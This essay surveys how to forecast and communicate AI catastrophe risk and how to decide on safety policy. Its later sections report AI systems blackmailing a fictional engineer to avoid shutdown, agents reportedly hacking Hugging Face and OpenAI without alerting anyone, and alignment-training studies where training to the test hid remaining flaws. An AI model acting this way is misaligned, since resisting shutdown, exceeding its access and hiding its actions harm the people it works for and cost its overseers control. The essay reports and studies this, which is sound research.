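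A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, called a reference class, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, but that is accurate enough to set prices. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor reject every proposed reference class, including extinct animals and the industrial revolution. They argue that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

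A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop.

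That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

They also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

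These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A test made up entirely of rare events would be much faster. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). We could therefore find out who exaggerates rare dangers in general, though this may reveal little about their judgment of AI.

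Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This political argument is the one most relevant to governments. A government that bans companies from publishing their AI models does them real harm, and it owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

They do not object to forecasting in general. In the preface to the essay's October 2026 reissue, they write that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good and that Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. They also support forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, which people can check.

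### Why refusing a number does not remove the estimate

People who defend numerical forecasts reply that anyone who recommends a policy is already making a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts about AI are so unreliable, and added that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

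They answer in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it only determines who has to make the argument. The danger could be large even if nobody has proved it. Alexander similarly argued against Cowen that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect safety.

Even people who distrust numerical probabilities find it hard to avoid them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. They tell the story to show that people interpret the same figure very differently, but it also shows that the figure revealed a disagreement the word "optimist" would have hidden.

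Numbers also make forecasters easier to hold to account. In the winter of 2021–22, some news articles predicted that Russia would not invade Ukraine, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone could follow the Metaculus forecasts as they changed and score them afterwards. Nobody will score a forecast of extinction in this way, but the forecaster can also forecast earlier events that would make extinction more or less likely.

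Another reader of the essay pointed out that any single figure for p(doom) depends on how people are expected to respond to the risk. If astronomers were certain that people would divert any large asteroid, they would put the chance of extinction by asteroid near zero, but people would still need to prepare to divert one. Similarly, a low p(doom) may already assume a great deal of safety work, so anyone who gives a figure should say what response they expect. Probabilities of AI catastrophe can still be useful, contrary to the reader's conclusion, because a forecaster can give separate figures for separate policies, although such conditional forecasts are difficult.

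The public's estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million when the question asked for "one in X" instead of a percentage. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, attributes the fall to anchoring, the pull of whatever numbers a person has in mind. A percentage brings to mind figures between 1 and 100, while "one in X" brings to mind the odds of winning a lottery. A speaker can guard against this by giving both forms, such as "0.4%, or one in 250", and checking that they would defend either.

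titotal also describes what he calls humility bias. A man who knows little about volcanoes is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there will be none, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. He was right to admit that he knew little, but that was no reason to choose 5%.

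titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. A bare percentage often does. The better remedy is to report the reasons and the weak points along with it, because a listener who is given only words has to guess the number.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to report how much of an estimate comes from ignorance in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He takes his method from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

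In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. You are about to roll the die and want to know whether a star will come up.

| Question | What counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the evidence supports a star? (Belief) | The one star you have seen | 1/6 |
| How much does not count against a star? (Plausibility) | That star and the three unseen sides | 4/6 |
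| How likely is a star? (probability) | One star among the three sides you have seen | 1/3 |

Lohn represents the evidence as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third, so the gap between them is the ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, both would equal the probability.

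Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The method assigns 0.8 Belief to the man's guilt and treats the remaining 0.2 as ignorance. It doesn't count the 0.2 as evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

A single probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] if they think nothing important is unknown, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they have almost no evidence either way. Both give 25% because Lohn calculates probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

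He applies this to the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, who started at 0.1% and 25%. The two groups could have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of catastrophe, certain of none, ignorance | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] |
| Belief | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Plausibility | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
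| Probability by Lohn's formula | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Probability if ignorance is split equally | 0.2505 | 0.4995 |

If these were the real figures, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how strong the evidence against it was and how much remained unknown. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, though, and Lohn presents them only as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the groups' different starting assumptions suggest different levels of Belief.

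The last row of the table, which is not in Lohn's paper, exposes a weakness in his formula. The formula treats the unknown evidence as if it would resemble the little that is known, so it derives the concerned group's probability of 25% from 0.2% of the possible evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would instead give about 50% for the concerned group and 25% for the sceptics. Neither division follows from the evidence. Belief and Plausibility reveal this old problem of turning ignorance into a probability, but they don't solve it.

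### Combining two experts

In one of Lohn's cases, expert A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and expert B puts it at 20%. Neither admits any ignorance, so their numbers for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If the experts have independent evidence, an analyst can multiply each of A's numbers by each of B's.

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
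|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29, and the result depends on how the analyst treats it. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 0.042, and plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is then 0.03, and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

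The answer changes much more if the experts' other 85% and 80% represented ignorance from the start, or if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the remaining 70% as ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts have no ignorance | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The experts have no ignorance | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Everything else is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
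| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opinions, 15% and 20%, can lead to a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, so an analyst who reports only the result leaves out most of what determined it.

Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either, because when there is no ignorance it treats 50% as neutral and any lower estimate as evidence against catastrophe. But suppose both experts started from a baseline of 1%, and separate evidence raised A to 15% and B to 20%. Each has then found strong evidence *for* catastrophe. A's evidence multiplied the odds by about 17.5 and B's by about 24.8. Multiplying the baseline odds of 1 to 99 by both gives odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. The analyst therefore has to ask what baseline each expert started from before combining their estimates.

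The experts may also have read the same articles, in which case counting their opinions as independent evidence would count the articles twice. For such cases, Lohn instead recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.052, between their individual figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

He admits that no rule is best in every case and that some produce strange results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a well-known example involving two doctors, and the same problem can arise with AI. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of extinction, another is 99% certain of utopia, and both give their last 1% to AI changing very little. Combining their views with Dempster's rule makes it certain that AI will change very little, because that is the only outcome both gave any weight.

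Lohn also concedes that experts' figures for Belief and Plausibility are attempts to quantify the unknowable, just as their probabilities are. The figures might be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication. He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event happening.

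Those two questions are worth asking even if nobody does the multiplication. The pair of figures is less helpful for making a decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. With a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32, the evidence alone doesn't determine whether to take it. The decision-maker still needs a single probability or a further rule, such as acting on Plausibility whenever the possible loss is severe enough. The drawback of that rule is that almost anything is plausible when little is known. Someone with hardly any evidence about AI would have to give both catastrophe and utopia a Plausibility near 1.

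### What "probably" and "possibly" mean to a reader

Most people express their uncertainty about AI in words, which others can interpret very differently. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He helped write a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked what odds the phrase meant, Kent said about 65%. This startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

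He proposed fixed meanings for a few expressions:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language false precision. He never got the table adopted as an official glossary.

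In Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, another CIA publication, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave the odds they thought various expressions conveyed. They agreed well on some expressions and hardly at all on others.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
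| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so someone who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% counted as 50%. The 50% for "possibly" therefore does not show that readers took it to mean an even chance. The respondents were professionals who dealt with such words every day, and the general public may well agree less about what they mean.

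"Probably" is a fairly informative word. When Amodei said that four major diseases would probably be relics in less than a decade, most of Wark's respondents would have taken him to mean a chance of roughly 60 to 80%. "Could" and "possibly" convey very little, so a listener can find almost nothing to disagree with in the sentence "AI could kill everyone."

Words also fail to distinguish between small probabilities, which are the subject of much of the dispute about extinction. The lowest expression in Kent's table covers about 2% to 12%. That range includes the experts' median of 3% in the 2022 tournament, but the superforecasters' 0.38% falls below it. Someone who calls extinction "very unlikely" could mean either figure, and a government might respond quite differently to each.

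### Whether admitting uncertainty costs a speaker trust

Speakers may choose vague or overconfident wording because they expect an honest range to make them look weak. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested that expectation in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In many of them, people received advice about sports matches, predicted the results, then rated the advice and the adviser.

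Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes studies that separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. Some advisers said "I am not sure, but I think" before naming a winner. Others gave a team a 57% chance, called it "more likely" to win, or predicted a total score between 197 and 217 points. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain. The exception was "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

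People also act on advice that includes a range. In Gaertig and Simmons (2023), *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, 17,615 participants in 12 studies made predictions and could earn money for accuracy. They then saw an adviser's best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

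Sports fans know that matches are unpredictable, so they may forgive a range in a match forecast more easily than in a statement of fact. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on statements of fact, with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read only that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read about tigers in India or global temperatures in the same three forms.

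| What participants read | Average trust in the number, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 |
| The figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 |

The small drop for the range was not statistically significant in this experiment. Across the four online experiments combined, a range reduced trust in the number, but only about a quarter as much as a sentence did. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Prior opinions about immigration didn't change how people responded to uncertainty in migration figures. In a test on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made readers see the figure as less certain but did not measurably reduce their trust in it.

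The sentence may have reduced trust more because it gave less information. Readers have to guess how large an error "somewhat higher or lower" implies, and participants did perceive more uncertainty when they read it, so some loss of trust is reasonable.

Experiments with AI systems as the advisers are less encouraging. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people received structured warnings about the risks of using chatbots for health information, and 116 did not. Average trust was 2.73 among those warned and 3.13 among the rest, but the warnings did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews similar findings that hedging made users less likely to accept an AI's answers without making users more accurate. It also cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which an AI's observed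 accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

All these experiments used questions with checkable answers, and none tested how people respond to a forecast of utopia or extinction. They still give a speaker some reason to prefer "10%, and probably between 3% and 25%" to "nobody really knows". They also show that a general warning can make people doubt everything equally, when they need to know which part to doubt.

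### How the International AI Safety Report words what it does not know

Official reports have to describe uncertainty to readers who may act on the exact wording. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues do this in several ways, some more informative than others.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, each with a historical parallel. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did. It might continue at its recent pace, like the decades of steady improvement in computer chips, or accelerate, like DNA sequencing after 2000. The scenarios are quite specific. In the one where progress continues at its recent pace, for example, AI can complete many professional computer tasks that would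 take a person a month.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities for them. In 2030, readers will be able to judge which scenario came closest, but not whether the OECD's forecast was good, because it allowed for every outcome from stagnation to human-level AI. The scenarios can help a government check whether its plans would work in all four cases, but they don't help one that can afford to prepare for only two.

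Elsewhere they give numbers. They cite a pilot study that asked whether AI progress might speed up so much that six years of advances would fit into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. They also cite experts who expected an even chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Because this forecast used numbers rather than the word "plausible", readers can now see that it was too slow. The best FrontierMath score in Todd's review had reached 94% by September 2026.

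The experts summarize the risk of loss of control in words. They write that current systems lack the abilities that would make it possible but are improving in relevant areas. Countries with very different policies nominated some of these experts, so agreement on a number would have been hard to reach. The wording separates what AI can do now from where it is heading, which a single percentage would blur. However, readers still can't tell whether the experts think the chance of losing control is one in three or one in a thousand.

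A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence from tests of AI systems as "weak plausibility". Someone who read only that phrase would probably feel reassured, but according to the review's conclusion, the rating reflects immature testing methods, not low risk. In evidence theory, the same lack of knowledge would make Plausibility *high*, because little would count against the event. Anyone who reports a "plausibility" therefore has to explain which meaning they intend.

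### Rewriting a vague claim

A listener could rewrite the claim that AI will probably make cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness relics of the past in less than a decade to state their own view. The figures here are invented, except for the estimate's rough size, which is based on the earlier chain of steps that gave between 6% and 10.8%.

> There is about a 10% chance that, by the end of 2036, each of these four conditions will cause less than a tenth of the death and disability per person worldwide that it caused in 2026, after adjusting for age. This assumes that governments do not halt AI development. Reasonable estimates run from 3% to 25%. The main doubt is whether trials, regulators and health services can move fast enough. The estimate should rise to 20% if, by the end of 2029, regulators in several large countries have approved AI-designed treatments for at least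 two of the four conditions after trials of half the usual length, and fall to 5% if they have not.

"Relics" now has a strict definition that people can check against health statistics. A speaker who meant only that treatments would exist should say so and give a higher figure. The range comes from varying the probabilities of four steps: powerful AI arrives in time, it makes all four conditions curable, trials keep up, and treatments reach nearly every patient. Low estimates give 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 3%, and high ones give 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.65, or about 25%.

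The last two sentences of the rewritten claim commit the speaker to something they have not said outright. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the later ones, so 10% is consistent only if the speaker gives the approvals a one-in-three chance:

1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 5% = 10%

A critic can ask whether one in three is realistic for trials that have barely begun. If the speaker agrees that 10% is closer, the same calculation gives 6.5%, so they have to either lower today's estimate or change what they would conclude in 2029.

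## Deciding what to do, including whether to work on alignment

Someone who gives the disease claim a 10% chance doesn't believe it, but may still have good reason to act on it. A health ministry with the same estimate might hire more staff to review drug trials, in case the cures come. Homeowners likewise insure against fires they don't expect.

### The break-even probability

Whether an unlikely claim is worth acting on depends on how much is at stake, what the action costs and how much it would help. For a measure against a disaster,

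break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cause a loss of 10,000 and that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure would be worth 1,000 if the disaster were otherwise certain, and proportionally less if it were not. It is therefore worth its cost if the probability of disaster is greater than that cost divided by 1,000.

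| Measure | Cost | Worth taking above | Expected benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Expected benefit if the risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.5 | 0.05% | 1 | 250 |
| Expensive | 200 | 20% | 1 | 250 |

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics initially put the probability of extinction at about 0.1%, and the concerned participants put it at about 25%. With these numbers, only the concerned group should take the expensive measure, but both groups should take the cheap one, so they can act on it without settling their disagreement.

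*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) sets out measures that people with opposed forecasts can support: keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, making developers more open, having independent auditors check them, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. Most of these measures would sacrifice little compared with halting AI development.

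The same arithmetic applies to hopeful claims. Suppose that faster drug trials would cost a country 2 and be worth 50 if the cures come. The trials are worthwhile if the cures are more than 4% likely, so someone who thinks they are 10% likely should support them. But suppose that closing the cancer wards would save 20 and do 500 worth of harm if the cures failed to arrive. Closing them would be worthwhile only if the cures were more than 96% likely.

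People argue mostly about how probable a risk is, but it is often harder to estimate what share of the risk an action would remove. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly for this reason. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### Garfinkel's cautious case for AI safety

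In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned most of the usual reasons for working on AI risk but still supported the work.

A popular argument at the time was that the long-term future matters most, that technology will change it, and that AI will probably change it more than almost anything else. Garfinkel accepted much of this but denied that it was enough to make AI worth working on. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done very little that would foreseeably help people today. The case for working on AI depends on leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way and will then last.

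Garfinkel also found gaps in more specific arguments. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but hardly anyone had studied whether it would, and a mid-sized war might not affect the distant future. Some decisions about AI might become permanent, but few past decisions have lasted for centuries, and it is hard to guess what would still be good in a very different world. The writing on catastrophic accidents came mostly from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. It relied on thought experiments, such as one in which a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production and it takes over the world. Garfinkel did not think these arguments were decisive, though he said the same of his own objections.

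He was also worried about his audience, because AI is fun to talk about and interest in it had become part of the community's culture. He told them to watch for "justification drift", where people's interest in AI stays constant while the reasons they give for it keep changing.

Even so, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about the work. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of improving the distant future, so being a plausible way to help was enough to put AI safety and governance well ahead of most alternatives. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on these problems with the very long term in mind. This small number matters in the break-even formula because an early researcher may remove a larger share of the risk than a later one. It is a good argument for more people to work on AI safety, but he left open how many.

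### Which of his doubts later evidence has answered

Garfinkel's complaint that there was little writing on the subject, and almost no detailed criticism, is out of date. Since then, Carlsmith has set out his six premises, Soares has objected to them, and sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have written long replies.

He also doubted that anyone could turn the paperclip story into something realistic. AI systems have since pursued goals in ways that nobody intended. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from the previous year in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports real incidents from the summer of 2026, in which groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting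 anyone. These cases show that such behaviour happens, but they are much weaker evidence that it could end civilisation.

Garfinkel also looks right to have disputed the older stories' assumption that human preferences were too subtle for a machine to learn. He replied that machines already learned many things nobody could define, such as how to recognise a face. One model in the blackmail tests evidently recognised blackmail, since it wrote in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but it went ahead anyway.

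He had also objected that in the stories a machine becomes capable first and receives its goal afterwards, whereas researchers usually train a system towards a goal from the start. Language models have weakened this objection, because developers first train them to predict all kinds of text and only then train them to behave well. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened largely because the second stage had gaps, so the model fell back on what it had learned in the first, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

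His doubt about sudden jumps still stands. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months instead of every seven, but the gains have come through a series of models rather than one leap by a single system. The question of leverage is also open and depends partly on speed. As someone later told Garfinkel, if the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, whoever had influenced its design would have had enormous leverage.

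The claim that alignment is neglected has held up least well. Kutasov and colleagues' study of alignment training alone has 11 authors, all but a few of whom would have noticeably increased the world's total number of alignment researchers in 2018. One more researcher probably matters less today, although there are also far more capable systems to study.

Garfinkel's own reasons changed as well. In a later online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he said he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still considered AI safety and governance high priorities. By his own test, that is a warning sign. He thought something had gone wrong in how the community reasoned, though he wasn't sure what, and that it might have made roughly the right decisions anyway. But reasons can also change because the evidence does. One way to tell is to ask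 whether the new reason would persuade someone who had never believed the old one. The incidents of 2026 might persuade such a person.

### How Anthropic plans for several cases

A company that builds AI has to plan without knowing how hard alignment will be. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic described three scenarios and what it would do in each.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic would do |
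|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough | Speed up the benefits, and perhaps help governments with problems such as shifts in power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods don't work, and press the world's institutions to stop |

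Anthropic called this a portfolio approach. It aimed most of its research at the intermediate scenario, where it is most likely to change the outcome, and made it a priority to find out which scenario was true. That may be difficult, because the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic therefore said it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. The company would be judging that evidence while earning money from the systems in question, which is a good reason to want outside judges. Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models and their safety.

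A high estimate of catastrophe isn't automatically a reason to do alignment research, because research could help in only some of the scenarios. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, all of it in cases where research could help. Another puts it at 60%, but 50 of those 60 points come from cases where alignment is impossible. If research removes a tenth of the risk it can affect, it lowers the first person's estimate by two percentage points and the second's by only one. The second person therefore has less reason to do the research, despite the higher estimate, and more reason to campaign for a halt.

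By June 2026, Anthropic was sorting its scenarios by the speed of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, it considered three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the direction, or AI designs its own successors. It thought the first was unlikely and the second was the most likely on present evidence. It was least sure how alignment would go in the third. Rare faults in today's models might grow as each model built the next, or the models might find solutions that people had missed.

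Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expected to do so itself if the other leading developers verifiably did too. It warned that a slowdown which only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Verifying a slowdown would be hard, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. TPR reports that by September, Amodei and other company heads were calling for a slowdown. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that self-improving AI could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it.

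### How well alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour learned in one setting to carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues measured this with fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, different kinds of extra training.

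| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | 3% |
| A larger set of those reasoned examples | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% or less |

The advice conversations are the most interesting case because advising someone else is very different from deciding whether to blackmail an engineer. They needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of reasoned examples, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who relied on it could end up with a test that no longer reveals a problem the model still has.

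The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. After training on scenarios like the test, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also concede that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, and that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work on larger models.

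For someone considering alignment work, this mixed record is more encouraging than a uniform one, because another researcher would have little to add if every method carried over, and the work might be hopeless if none did. But nobody has tried these methods on a system far more capable than its makers, so the fall from 22% to 1% can't be used to estimate the share of extinction risk that alignment research removes.

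### Regulating a risk that nobody can measure

Governments make this decision on behalf of people who may disagree with them. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against using extinction probabilities in policy. He contends that governments need not wait for exact figures, and points out that they already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification by estimating risks they can't calculate. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

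Taken strictly, maximin would reject most AI regulation. Even if a rule halves the chance of extinction, the worst case is still extinction, and the rule adds costs. Only a rule that made extinction impossible would pass. Tokson seems to mean that reducing a serious risk can be worth the cost even if the size of the risk is uncertain. That is right, but judging whether it is worth the cost requires at least a rough probability, and so does calling a risk "nontrivial".

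Tokson takes his figure from a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts gave a 10% or higher chance of human extinction or something equivalent. The median among AI experts in the 2022 tournament was lower, at 3% for extinction by 2100. With the invented numbers above, a government that used either figure would take the cheap measure and refuse the expensive one.

He concedes that regulation might still be unjustified if the benefits it blocked were likely to outweigh the harm it prevented. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases therefore has a real argument against strict rules, but they should discount that expectation for uncertainty just as they would a fear.

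### Plans that can change

Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI to planning for a war over Taiwan, which a government prepares for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected route. These include hiring people who understand AI, building the capacity to test it and setting up places to discuss it with other countries. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety rules if powerful AI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it is further off.

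They also suggest using different kinds of evidence to time different policies. Security rules should respond to what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Help for workers can start once the effects on jobs are visible, but legislators have to create the programmes years earlier.

A plan of this kind needs triggers, which are observable events that prompt people to reconsider it. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second example shows why triggers need careful wording. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, but people still chose most of the research directions. Whether that meets the trigger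 depends on whether writing code counts as research.

Sarma and colleagues advise against triggers that set off a fixed response, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. That history could equally support firmer commitments, since a government that promises only to reassess can keep reassessing indefinitely instead of acting. A reasonable compromise is to set in advance who must review the plan and by when, but leave the decision open.

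Preparing too early and preparing too late are also not equally harmful. A country that prepares twenty years too early has spent money on testing and expertise that it can mostly use anyway, while one that prepares too late may face dangerous systems without safeguards. But badly designed early rules can also do harm by protecting large companies from smaller rivals, holding back tools for defence and discouraging research. This harm is easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that were never made.

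### A broader safety movement

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments do far too little to prevent catastrophes, but they think warnings about extinction, though sincere, are wrong and get in the way. In the October 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they said they would argue for a "big tent" safety movement that is less centred on extinction and superintelligence.

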